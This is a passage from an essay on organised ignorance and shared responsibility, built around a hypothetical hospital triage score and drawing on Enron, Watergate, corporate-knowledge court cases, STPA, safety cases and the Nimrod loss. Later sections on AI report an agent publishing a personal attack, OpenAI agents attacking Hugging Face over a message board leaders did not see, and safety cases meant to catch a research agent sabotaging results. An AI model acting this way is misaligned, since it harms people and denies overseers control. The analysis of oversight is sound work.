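In the hospital case so far, nobody has kept knowledge apart to avoid responsibility. The developer, the IT staff and the ward manager each knew one fact because of their jobs. *Culpable Ignorance in a Collective Setting* discusses ignorance of facts separately from ignorance that arises when people suppress knowledge. Suppression seems clearly worse, but an outsider may be unable to tell it from an ordinary failure to share information.

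### Telling the cases apart

Organisations keep knowledge apart for at least three reasons. One is division of labour. A ward manager has patients to look after, so she doesn't study data feeds, though nobody would stop her from asking about them. Another is security or privacy, which organisations protect through compartmentalization, letting people know only what their own task requires. Hospitals hide medical records from most of their staff, and armed forces hide plans so that one spy can't betray them all. A third is to keep anyone from being blamed. Organized ignorance is a separation that somebody sets up or maintains for this purpose.

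Anyone who organizes ignorance will probably call it one of the other two. Three questions help to check:

- Who chose the separation, or kept it after learning what it might hide, and what did they gain?
- Can a warning travel upward to someone who has to respond?
- Does anyone have the job of combining what different people know, with enough access and authority to do it?

Suppose the director of emergency care hears that two patients with low scores have collapsed overnight in the same month. A doctor offers to compare a year of night scores with what happened to the patients, and the director tells him not to. She has the developer send all fault reports to the hospital's lawyers, who file them. She forbids the IT staff to discuss the feed with outsiders, and she stops the ward from recording the scores of patients who collapse. She says these rules protect patients' privacy and the developer's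 trade secrets, and she still doesn't know that the score is wrong.

Compare her hospital with the original one, and with one that has strict privacy rules but no wish to hide anything:

| | Original hospital | Strict privacy rules | Director who avoids finding out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the separation? | Nobody in particular | Managers, to protect patients | The director, after a warning |
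| Can a warning reach someone who must respond? | No | Yes | No, it stops with the lawyers |
| Does anyone combine the facts? | No | Yes, one safety officer sees scores and outcomes | No, and she refused an offer to do it |

The safety officer makes the director's excuse hard to believe. If privacy were the director's only concern, she could have let one person see both sets of records under a promise of confidentiality. Secrecy for a good reason normally limits how many people can put the facts together, but it rarely requires that nobody can.

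The original hospital also fails on the last two questions, so the family can accuse it of negligence. Only the question about who chose the separation distinguishes it from the hospital whose director avoids finding out. That question is the hardest to answer, because people seldom write down that they would rather not know. Motives are also forgotten over time, so a new director might inherit these rules and sincerely believe they protect privacy. She would become responsible for keeping them once she had reason to suspect what they hid.

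### Watergate and Enron

People sometimes say openly that they don't want to know something. Simon (2004), in *Wrongs of Ignorance and Ambiguity*, recounts how the treasurer of President Nixon's re-election committee asked its finance chairman, Maurice Stans, why Gordon Liddy, who was planning the Watergate burglary, had requested $83,000. Stans replied, "I do not want to know and you do not want ..."

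Simon distinguishes this deliberate ignorance from calculated ambiguity, in which people speak so vaguely that they can later deny what they meant. According to legend, Henry II asked, "Will no one rid me of this turbulent priest?", and his knights killed Thomas Becket. Boeing's plan to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an older function may be another example, although the House committee couldn't decide whether Boeing's later omissions were deliberate.

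Simon's account of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, shows that an organisation can appoint someone to put the facts together and still fail to do it. That August, an employee, Sherron Watkins, warned the chief executive about improper accounting and self-dealing. Enron's general counsel asked the law firm Vinson & Elkins to investigate, even though the firm had worked on some of the transactions in question and Watkins had advised against using it for that reason.

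Enron's lawyers, Vinson & Elkins, decided not to second-guess the accounting judgements of the company's auditor, Arthur Andersen. They interviewed only ten people, most of them senior and most with a personal or professional stake in the matter. They also accepted the board's approval of the transactions without asking its members how closely they had looked. The board had looked very little. It overestimated how much two senior officers were checking, and both reported to Andrew Fastow, the executive whose partnerships were doing the deals. The board and the managers had themselves been reassured by what they took to be the law firm's approval.

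Everyone relied on somebody else's judgement, and the chain of reliance was circular. An outsider who checked would have found that Enron had both a route for warnings and a person to investigate them. But a committee that the board set up after the collapse concluded that the scope of the investigation had largely predetermined its result.

It is less clear that the lawyers were ignorant. In their letter to Enron, they listed the main objections to the accounting under the heading "Bad Cosmetics", but they treated these as a matter for the board's discretion and avoided finding out whether the objections were correct.

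### Choosing not to know

Experiments suggest that ordinary people, not only crooks, behave like this. In 2007, Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang asked people to choose between two ways of dividing money with a stranger. One option gave the chooser $6 and the stranger $1, and the other gave them $5 each. Of 19 choosers, 74 per cent picked the equal split.

Another 32 people faced the same choice between $6 and $5 for themselves, but weren't told which option was better for the stranger. There was an even chance that the $6 option would also give the stranger more. They could click a button to find out for free, but 44 per cent didn't. Among those for whom the $6 option gave the stranger less, as in the first version, only about 38 per cent chose the equal split.

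Dana and his colleagues also put two people in charge together. The stranger received $1 only if both chose the selfish option, so either could have prevented that outcome. About 65 per cent chose the selfish option, compared with 26 per cent of people who decided alone. These groups were small, but both changes are common at work, where information is often available on request and several people usually sign off on a decision.

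Linh Vu and colleagues combined later experiments of this kind in a 2023 meta-analysis of 6,531 participants and 33,603 decisions. On average, 40 per cent of people avoided easily available information about how their choice would affect others. People behaved altruistically 15.6 percentage points less often when they could stay ignorant than when the experimenters told them the consequences.

Some people who don't click to learn the consequences may be lazy or incurious rather than looking for an excuse. But the meta-analysis also found that people who chose to learn the consequences were more generous than people who were told automatically. That fits with selfish people opting out and leaving a more generous group who look.

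For an organisation, how little it took to produce the effect matters more than its size. Nobody told the participants to stay ignorant or punished them for asking. A hospital could get a similar result by providing the list of omitted values only on request. Sending the list to the developer automatically would remove the choice of whether to ask, and much of the temptation to stay ignorant.

People can also avoid full knowledge by delegating to AI. In 2025, Nils Köbis and colleagues reported in *Nature* on 13 experiments with more than 8,000 participants. In one task, people reported the result of a die roll and earned more for higher numbers. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported the number themselves. When they had to delegate the reporting to a machine by writing explicit rules, about 75 per cent were honest. When they could only set the machine a goal on a scale from accuracy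 to profit, 12 to 16 per cent were honest.

Participants who set the machine's goal to profit did not have to ask it to lie. They presumably had a good idea what it would do, so their case is closer to Henry II's remark than to the unclicked button. The experiments involved small sums and invented tasks. Still, a manager who tells an AI agent to "reduce waiting times" can benefit from conduct she would have been embarrassed to order. Human assistants offer some protection, because in the same research they refused fully dishonest instructions much more often than the AI models did.

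### A duty to ask

David Luban, Alan Strudler and David Wasserman argue in "Moral Responsibility in the Age of Bureaucracy" (Michigan Law Review, 1992) that if large organisations predictably leave people ignorant, perhaps their members shouldn't be able to plead ignorance so easily. A bureaucracy divides knowledge as well as work. Someone giving an order may not know how subordinates will carry it out, and someone obeying it may not know what it is for. If responsibility required full knowledge at the moment of acting, hardly anyone in a bureaucracy would be responsible for what it did. Luban and his co-authors therefore argue that members have duties before that moment to try to find out what is going on and to report potential problems to their superiors.

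The argument resembles the one for holding a drunk driver responsible, which traces his responsibility back to his choice to drink. An employee can know that facts go missing where she works, even if she can't know in advance which ones. A duty to mobilise others begins when people have some reason to expect harm. By contrast, the duty in this argument begins with the job itself, so it also applies to an employee who has never noticed anything odd.

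A duty to investigate one's organisation could easily become too demanding. A porter at a hospital with thousands of staff can't investigate everything the hospital does. Skerker (2013), in *Seeking a Variable Standard of Individual Moral Responsibility in Organizations*, is wary of blaming people for what their organisation hid from them. He ties blame to a person's power, intentions and knowledge, and thinks that members are responsible for a collective action only if they meant to contribute to that particular action. On his view, an executive who argues and votes against a policy doesn't become responsible for it merely because she accepted the voting procedure.

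The two positions conflict less than they seem to. The porter could be to blame for ignoring a colleague's worry but not for a patient's death. Skerker also allows that senior people may share responsibility for what their subordinates do if their orders created the conditions for it. That describes the director who sent the fault reports to the lawyers. Her rule of silence gave the IT staff who obeyed it a much better excuse than she has.

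Secrecy complicates the duty to ask, since some employees shouldn't learn the answer. But they can usually ask whether a check was done without asking for the results. An IT worker with no right to see medical records can still ask, "Has someone compared the scores with the outcomes?" If nobody has, or nobody is allowed to, he can learn this important fact without seeing the records.

### What the bank knew

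A court has to decide whether a company knew something even when no employee can be shown to have known all of it. American courts have sometimes done this by combining what different employees knew. Under the collective knowledge doctrine, a corporation is deemed to know "the sum of what all of its employees know", as Covington's *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (2026) puts it. The decision most closely associated with the doctrine is *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987), from the First Circuit, a federal appeals court.

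Banks had to report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the government. On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, a customer named James McDonough handed a single teller at one branch between two and four cheques, each for less than $10,000. The teller gave him all the cash at once, always more than $10,000. The bank filed no reports until May 1985, after a grand jury had subpoenaed it.

The judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the total of what its employees knew through their work. If employee A knew one part of the reporting requirement, B another and C a third, the bank knew them all. The jury convicted the bank on 31 counts but acquitted its co-defendants, McDonough and two head tellers.

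On appeal, the bank argued that the instruction let the jury convict it for running a poor communications network. The First Circuit disagreed. It reasoned that large companies divide their operations into small components, so a company's knowledge of an operation is the sum of what people know about its components, even if the people handling one component don't know what the others are doing. Otherwise, a company could plead innocence because no individual had received all the information and grasped its full importance.

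The facts of the case don't match the hospital's, although the reasoning seems to fit the hospital perfectly. The court approved adding up fragments of knowledge where there was good evidence that individuals knew everything that mattered. A former teller testified that one of the head tellers knew the withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to file because McDonough was "a good customer". An internal memo had explained the rule to branch managers and head tellers, and an auditor had discussed it with both head tellers. Employees suspected that McDonough was a bookmaker and was arranging his withdrawals to avoid the reports.

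Adding up what employees knew also settled only half of the charge. The crime required wilfulness too, and the judge did not let the jury find that just by pooling innocent facts. Jurors had to find either that an employee had acted wilfully or that the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference" to its duties. In judging indifference, they could consider how the bank had informed its staff, checked on them and responded to what it learned. That comes close to a test of whether the bank had arranged to stay ignorant.

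According to *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm*, the First Circuit drew on earlier cases from the trucking industry. Most courts that have since considered the doctrine have accepted it but use it sparingly, and a few have declined to follow it.

### A breach worth $78

A later case shows how much can depend on the word "knowingly". Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC) advised the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission on rules for recycling slightly radioactive materials, and promised it had no conflicts of interest. The government said SAIC was also working for companies with a stake in those rules. The jury awarded $78 for breach of contract, but it also found that SAIC had knowingly submitted 60 false claims for payment and made 17 false statements, which brought the total to $6,499,096.83.

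In *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (SAIC) (2010), the D.C. Circuit overturned the judgment on the false claims and ordered a new trial because the trial judge had told jurors to treat the employees' knowledge "as if it was added together and combined into one collective pool of information". Under that instruction, the jury could have found that SAIC acted knowingly even if no employee knew about both the government contract and the conflicting work, and even if the company had taken reasonable steps to look for conflicts.

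The D.C. Circuit didn't think companies could escape liability under the False Claims Act by keeping people apart. The Act defines "knowingly" to include deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth. Congress wanted to catch "ostrich-like" officers who insulate themselves from what their subordinates are doing, but not to punish honest mistakes or ordinary negligence. If a company's structure prevented it from learning that its claims were false, the government can use that structure as evidence of deliberate ignorance or recklessness, but it loses if it can't prove either.

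The ruling concerns a civil claim under one statute and does not overrule the First Circuit, which dealt with a criminal prosecution. But the two approaches give different results for the hospital. If we add up the three facts, the original hospital knew that its patients were in danger. Under the D.C. Circuit's standard, it did not know, unless it was reckless in failing to look. The director who avoids finding out would struggle to avoid responsibility under either approach.

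### What adding up can prove

Adding up employees' knowledge shows that the facts were inside the organisation, so a search could have found them. This supports the claim that the organisation *should* have known. But it doesn't show that anyone had drawn the conclusion, meant harm or wanted the facts kept apart, because employees' combined knowledge can be the same in an innocent muddle as in a cover-up.

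Size also distorts the result, because a company with 50,000 employees holds so many facts that, with hindsight, somebody can nearly always assemble a few of them into a warning. Diamantis complains in *Functional Corporate Knowledge* that the law uses the same doctrine for all corporations, although what knowledge means in practice varies with a company's size and industry. He suggests that lawyers turn to social epistemology, the study of how groups know things.

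A worse problem is that adding up everyone's knowledge can reward an organisation for making sure nobody discovers a danger. Suppose the hospital had asked the developer never to test what happens when a laboratory value is missing. Nobody would then know that a missing value lowers the score, so the hospital would not count as knowing. Yet it would have counted as knowing if it had run the test and mislaid the result.

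Australian lawyers have developed an approach that handles this case better, which the legal scholar Elise Bant calls systems intentionality. It treats the systems, policies and practices that a company adopts and keeps as evidence of what the company intends and knows. We ask what the system would be for, and what its operator would have to know, given how it works. We don't need to find an employee with a guilty mind, or piece one together from what several employees knew. For example, a rule that sends fault reports to people who only file them is hard to explain except as a way of keeping the reports from anyone who might act on them.

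In *Productivity Partners v ACCC* (2024), Australia's High Court upheld a finding of unconscionable conduct against a college that had removed two checks on its enrolments. The checks protected students from recruiters who signed them up for unsuitable courses and government loans. The college's knowledge of what the checks were for mattered to the decision. In a related rule, Australia's federal Criminal Code lets prosecutors establish a company's fault by proving that its corporate culture encouraged or tolerated the offence.

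The approach works best when there is a system to examine. At the original hospital, nobody designed anything to keep the facts apart, so until the first warning, negligence seems a more accurate charge than intention. One could argue that having no way to combine the facts was itself a practice, and that it becomes more deliberate the longer it continues after a warning.

### Secrecy around AI

Commercial secrecy gives AI companies an ordinary reason to keep knowledge apart. In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) drew on 15 earlier papers and interviews with 27 AI professionals to identify 20 conditions under which, they argue, nobody can be held to account for an AI system. They found a link from one of these conditions, commercial secrecy, to another, opacity. A computer scientist told them that even the uses of an AI system would be "almost" a trade secret, because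 they reveal the company's target market.

Some of their conditions closely match the hospital's problems. In what they call nominal responsibility, a person is responsible on paper but has no authority to intervene. Other conditions involve responsibility shared within one organisation or along a supply chain. Interviewees also described people who build AI systems without knowing about their profession's ethical guidelines, a condition the researchers hadn't found in the earlier papers.

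The study is weaker evidence that companies keep themselves ignorant on purpose. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that organisations exploit the absence of accountability. But claims that companies deliberately describe AI as inevitable or ungovernable came up in 27 passages of the literature and only 4 of the interviews. The researchers suggest that professionals either don't notice this or take it for granted, but scholars may instead be overestimating how deliberate it is. The interviews came from an earlier project on accountability in general, and they record what professionals think, not what investigators found inside a company.

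Nguyen and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that in some arrangements no amount of effort can make anyone accountable, but they add that this holds only as long as the arrangement stays the same. That qualification matters here because an organisation that could change the arrangement and prefers not to is making a choice. Their example is OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code. For more than a week, nobody could identify the person running it, although that person could have come forward at any time.

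AI laboratories also have security reasons for secrecy. A thief who copied a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, could run the model without the developer's safeguards. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had tightened its internal secrecy because of fears of foreign spying. Staff developing OpenAI's o1 model had to check that colleagues were also on the project before discussing it in shared offices.

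This compartmentalization has a respectable purpose, but it keeps information from journalists and regulators as well as from rivals and thieves. A laboratory may have several motives for it, so it is more useful to ask whether warnings can get through and whether anyone can see across all the projects. A laboratory could protect its secrets and still give a small safety team access to every project, with the authority to stop any of them. Nothing in OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack suggests that anyone hid the agents' message board from the leaders who needed to know about it. But the warning had no reliable way to reach them, which is a fault whatever the motive.

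### Protecting the person who speaks up

An employee who cannot raise a concern through official channels may have to raise it another way, and AI companies have sometimes made that expensive. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. OpenAI then said it would not enforce the terms.

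California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the most capable models from punishing certain employees for telling the authorities about a catastrophic risk, broadly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The largest developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with directors and officers at least every quarter. These rules help warnings reach the people in charge and make it harder for them to claim they didn't know.

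But the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. To go to the authorities, they need reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger. Someone with only one piece of the evidence usually can't meet that standard. An engineer who sees an odd message board or a gap in a data feed may have nothing to report that suggests a catastrophe, and may not be in a covered job.

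European law is more accommodating. The EU's AI Act extends existing EU whistleblower rules to breaches of the Act. Those rules protect contractors and suppliers' staff as well as employees, and cover reasonable suspicions. The EU's AI Office also has a channel for anonymous reports. So an engineer at a company that supplies tools for AI agents could report a suspicious omission, and somebody at the company using those tools could report what happened next. The reports would still have to concern a possible breach of the law, and someone at the AI Office would have to notice that they described the same problem.

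## Can hazard analyses and safety cases hold the understanding that no person holds?

Two engineers at different companies can each send a regulator an accurate report, and a danger can still go unnoticed because nobody reads the reports together. The aviation, rail and nuclear industries have spent decades working on ways to combine such facts before an accident. One is hazard analysis, a systematic search for the ways a system could cause harm. Another is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Either might bring together what a hospital's staff know about a triage score without requiring any one of them to know it all.

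### Working backwards from the harm

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed a hazard analysis method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA. Older methods mostly look for parts that might fail. The *STPA Primer* explains that STPA also covers accidents caused by design flaws or unsafe interactions between parts. STPA therefore suits the hospital, where nothing is broken.

STPA treats safety as a control problem. A controller, which may be a person or a computer, gives instructions, receives feedback, and relies on a picture of the situation called its process model. Thomas (2024) gives the example of a lander whose computer is meant to switch off the thrusters after touchdown. The landing legs vibrate as they unfold, and the sensors register this as contact with the ground. The process model now wrongly indicates that the lander has touched down, so the computer switches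 off the thrusters in mid-air and the lander crashes.

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) sets out four steps that a small team at the hospital could follow before anyone suspects a problem.

The team first names the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Here the loss is death or lasting harm that prompt care would have prevented, and the hazard is that a seriously ill patient waits longer than is safe. The team can write this down without knowing about laboratory values.

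Next, the team draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives instructions and where the feedback comes from. The director decides when the ward uses the score. The ward manager decides which patient sees a doctor next, relying mainly on the score to judge how ill each patient is. The score depends on the data feed. The diagram also shows that nobody tells the developer when a low-scoring patient collapses.

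In the third step, the team looks for unsafe control actions. An instruction can be unsafe in four ways, and the team tries each on the ward manager's decision to send a patient to a doctor:

| How the action could be unsafe | What it would mean on the ward |
|---|---|
| She doesn't take it | A seriously ill patient stays in the waiting area |
| She takes it when she shouldn't | A patient with a sprained wrist takes the only free doctor |
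| She takes it too late or in the wrong order | A seriously ill patient sees a doctor, but hours too late |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | A patient returns to the waiting area halfway through an examination |

Finally, the team works out loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe action could come about. A competent ward manager might leave a seriously ill patient waiting because a low score makes her think the patient can safely wait. The score could be low because the program handles correct data badly, or because the data are wrong, late or missing. To check for missing data, the team has to ask the developer how a missing value affects the score, and the IT staff whether any values are ever missing. The developer replies that the score is too low without one particular value, and the IT staff reply that the night feed omits that value. The team can now write down that seriously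 ill patients are waiting at night, which nobody at the hospital knew.

STPA gives the team the questions to ask, so nobody has to guess which facts are worth passing on. The team also has fewer combinations to consider, because it starts from a harm and follows only the connections that could lead to it.

This example makes the method look easier than it is, because we already knew what to look for. A real score might use dozens of values, and the team would produce a long list of scenarios. A tired analyst might write "data missing", assume the software can handle it, and never call the developer. The IT staff might say the feed is complete, because it contains everything its original users wanted. And if the developer has never tested the score with missing values, the team will learn only that nobody knows how they affect it.

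According to Thomas (2020), the causes that STPA can uncover include flawed assumptions and missing requirements. A team at Boeing that asked why MCAS might push the nose down at the wrong time would soon have had to consider a false sensor reading, and then whether pilots would really respond within four seconds.

### An argument with its gaps showing

Once the team has found the hazards, somebody has to decide whether the hospital has dealt with them well enough. A safety case sets out the reasons. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the idea in 1965, and engineers have since used it for cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. Writers usually divide the main claim into smaller ones until they can support each with evidence. A fragment for the hospital might look like this, with invented evidence:

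- **Main claim:** The hospital can safely use the score at night to decide who waits.
- **Argument:** This is true if the score is accurate when it has all its data, it has all its data at night, and staff notice any waiting patient who gets worse.
  - **Claim 1:** With complete data, the score ranks seriously ill patients near the top. *Evidence:* a trial on the records of 4,000 patients.
  - **Claim 2:** The data are complete at night. *Evidence:* none so far.
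  - **Claim 3:** Staff notice patients who get worse. *Evidence:* records of hourly checks.

A director who has never heard of the laboratory value can see that nothing supports the second claim, but only because the writer separated it from the first. If the writer had combined them into "the score is accurate", the trial would seem to support the whole statement, and the director would not notice the gap.

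By Hills's standard, the safety case doesn't itself understand why the score is safe or unsafe, because grasping an explanation means having a set of abilities, and a document has none of them. If the hospital started using a different feed at weekends, the safety case would still cover only nights, but a person who had grasped the argument would ask whether the weekend feed was complete.

The document records the reasons as well as the conclusion, so it contains more than the ward manager's one-line warning or a pilot's card of landing speeds. A reader can work through those reasons in an afternoon instead of interviewing three departments. However, *Clear, Compelling Arguments* notes that safety cases can become long, with analyses of the whole system and of its components. The longer a safety case is, the less likely it is that anyone reads all of it.

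### The Nimrod nobody had properly checked

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case. In *The Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave (2009) reports that the manufacturer, BAE Systems, drew it up with the Ministry of Defence team responsible for the Nimrod, and that the defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser.

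Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the review, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". It was full of errors and missed the key dangers. He thought the people preparing it would have found the danger and prevented the accident if they had taken proper care. They assumed that an aircraft that had flown successfully for 30 years must be "safe anyway", so the work became, according to the review's summary, essentially a paperwork and "tickbox" exercise.

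The review found that BAE Systems had left 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified", and had not told its customer how much remained unfinished. The ministry's team signed off the work without reading the reports carefully, and QinetiQ supported it without reading any of them.

So the file contained some evidence of its own weakness, as the hospital's does where it has nothing to support the second claim. Anyone who read through the list of hazards could have asked why so many were unresolved. A careful reader might still have missed the fatal danger, because the analysis of it was poor, but would have had good reason to reject the safety case.

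In November 2004, a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes the review's view that this should have been a "wake up call". It adds that managing airworthiness had become a part-time duty and that the organisation had lost technical skills. Three organisations had taken part in the safety case, and each could point to the others' work, much as Enron's board, lawyers and auditors did.

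Haddon-Cave therefore wanted clearer personal responsibility as well as better documents. He told the *Piper 25* oil and gas conference in 2013 that many of his 84 recommendations concerned clarifying who was responsible and simplifying the process. The government accepted 80 of them, and he particularly welcomed its plan for a new structure of "duty holders" in a statement of December 2009. Duty holders are senior people in the chain of command who answer personally for the risk to life from the aircraft they operate and must stop the flying if that risk becomes unacceptable.

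A duty holder knows that others may hold them to account, which is half of the tracing condition. Whether they also understand the aircraft well enough depends on what they read and whom they question. Haddon-Cave tried to make this understanding easier to gain, too. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* lists his principles for a better document, which should be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite". "Home-grown" may be the most important of these. People learn a lot about a system by arguing over what could go wrong with it, so an organisation that pays a contractor to do this gets the document but learns little. He also recommended discouraging the widespread use of PowerPoint, which he told a nuclear industry audience leads people to watch rather than think (Haddon-Cave, 2017).

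### An office that remembers the design

Nuclear operators also have to deal with people leaving. The World Nuclear Association's *Implementation of the Design Authority Within a Nuclear Operating Organization* (2017) points out that a plant will run for 40 years or more, probably longer than the careers of its designers and staff. Someone who replaces a valve in a plant's thirtieth year may never have met anyone who knows why the designers chose the old one.

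In 2003, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published INSAG-19, a report on preserving the integrity of a nuclear plant's design throughout its life. It describes a design authority, an office inside the operating company that maintains knowledge of the whole plant. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation defines the design authority as the part of the organisation with the responsibility and knowledge to maintain the plant's design and the overall basis for its safety. Other organisations, called responsible designers, keep the detailed knowledge of particular systems.

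The regulator doesn't expect one person to know everything, and says the design authority works through the "collective capabilities of individual post holders". That phrase closely describes integrated understanding, in which specialists know the parts and one office is responsible for knowing how they fit together and whom to ask about each.

That office can also refuse changes to the design. The World Nuclear Association proposes that it should control and approve them, and review the original assumptions when experience or research casts doubt on them. A similar office at Boeing might have stopped engineers from extending MCAS to low speeds until somebody had repeated the safety analysis. At the hospital, it would have had to approve the night feed before the score could depend on it.

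Setting up an office doesn't guarantee that it will do its job. The ministry team that was supposed to understand the Nimrod aircraft approved reports its members hadn't read properly. A design authority needs enough experts, enough time, and managers who accept its refusals.

### Looking for proof that it's safe

Leveson thinks confirmation bias is a deeper problem for safety cases than careless readers. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists it first among her criticisms. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to seek evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. According to a colleague's summary on an engineers' mailing list, she has also suggested that a regulator who reads the finished argument may adopt its writers' way of thinking instead of challenging it. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research suggesting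 that producing a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult or even impossible.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reply that some objections to safety cases rest on false premises, such as that engineers write them only after development ends. But they accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk. Peter Ladkin (2014) asked on the mailing list why, if the bias is such a big problem, it doesn't badly affect the engineers who check aircraft designs for the US aviation authority, who don't use safety cases.

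Ladkin's question seems less reassuring since the 737 MAX, which Boeing employees helped the FAA certify. The 737 MAX still supports part of his point, since people can evidently become too confident in a design without writing a safety case. But an organisation that uses safety cases should assume that the people who write them will be biased too.

STPA can help here because its users start from the opposite question, how patients might come to harm. The writers of the safety case then have to answer every scenario those users found. The hospital could also pay a doctor from another department to attack the argument. She would have a reason to separate the first two claims, whereas a project manager who wanted the score in use by Monday would be tempted to treat them as one.

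### Who can stop a frontier AI model?

Researchers have begun to apply hazard analyses and safety cases to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Mylius observed in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) that all the leading companies had published safety frameworks, but none described in detail a structured way of finding hazards. He applied STPA to a published sketch of a safety case for keeping an AI system under control. He found causes of harm that a less structured search might miss, and he recommends using STPA alongside capability tests and emergency plans. But the case was hypothetical, so no company had to delay a model because of his findings.

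The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has set out to sketch safety cases for models more advanced than those that existed when it began. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), by researchers at the institute, imagines an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by producing false results. The developer would train the agent through debates in which another very capable system points out flaws in its answers. The argument depends on four claims:

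1. The agent has become good at debating.
2. An agent that debates well is mostly honest.
3. It won't become much less honest after deployment.
4. The company can tolerate some mistakes.

Specialists could test the first claim fairly directly, and managers could plan for the fourth. The second is an open research problem, which people at the company couldn't solve just by sharing what they know. The sketch shows exactly where the argument lacks support, but most of its readers are other researchers, who aren't running a model that they could stop.

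Companies were slower to write safety cases. None had published one as of January 2025, according to *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025). On 28 September 2026, two months after discovering that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. OpenAI wants developers to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because new and complex behaviour emerges as models become more capable.

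Under OpenAI's proposed safety guidelines for frontier AI training, several senior leaders should review the safety case, and each should be able to veto the run, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. They include the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The leaders in charge of the run should also answer for the safety case and for the response to any incident, including in their performance reviews.

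Under Jiang and Naumov's strict definition, three people who can each stop a run are all responsible if it causes harm. That leaves no gap in responsibility, but each reviewer might still assume that the other two have read the document more carefully. The run's leaders also have a strong interest in finishing it. The guidelines partly address this by calling for dissents and a pre-mortem, in which people imagine that the run has gone wrong and explain how.

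In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz says he would like the board and technical staff to have vetoes as well, so that one level of management doesn't hold all the power. He has a point about technical staff, since an internal team at OpenAI noticed the agents' message board before the leaders who later had to decide whether to resume the tests. He welcomes the guidelines but doubts that following all of them would make an adequate safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

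They also cover only this kind of training, not a model's use inside the company or its release to the public, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model could move from one stage to the next. It also said its decisions "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group, a body of senior staff, and overseen by a committee of the board. The word "may" leaves it unclear whether anyone has to read the complete argument from training to release.

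Outsiders also each see only part of it. In September, OpenAI listed reviews of its safety cases among the tasks that third parties could do, according to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti*. By November it had signed agreements with four organisations, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes a different job for each. Apollo Research asks whether models could covertly work against their developers, Goodfire studies what happens inside models during training, METR examines alignment and monitoring in the largest training run, and Transluce looks for weaknesses in OpenAI's own tests. ITPro does not mention any of them having the power to stop a run.

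These organisations also can't always publish what they learn. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo can use information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. So even if each of the four produces a good report, somebody will still have to work out what the reports imply together. OpenAI could ask one of them, or a fifth organisation, to do that for the whole safety case.

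There is some reason to worry that safety documents will promise more care than goes into them. David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with its models, left the company and described its culture as "broken". Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* quotes him as saying that the company fails to take the care he believes is needed as it moves from one launch to the next. This is one former employee's view, and OpenAI had only just begun to introduce safety cases. But the Nimrod shows how little a document can achieve if people write it mainly because the schedule requires it.

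### What the director could now say

Suppose the hospital's director has a twelve-page safety case with the STPA results attached. She still can't calculate a score or trace a data feed, but she can see which claims her decision depends on, who vouches for each one and what evidence supports it. If she finds no evidence that the night data are complete, she can refuse to let the ward use the score at night until the IT staff have checked.

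If all the claims have good support and something else goes wrong, she can tell a patient's family why she thought the score was acceptable and whom she relied on. Only that explanation seemed to require a single person who understood the whole decision. She still has to understand it herself, but the safety case makes that practical. Without it, she would have had to interview everyone, and she might not have known what to ask.

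Her signature doesn't prove that she has grasped the argument. A colleague could test her by crossing out a piece of evidence and asking which conclusions no longer follow. If she understands the argument, she'll say, for example, that without the hourly checks the hospital can't let low-scoring patients wait as long. The Nimrod's independent adviser, who had read none of the reports, couldn't have answered such a question.

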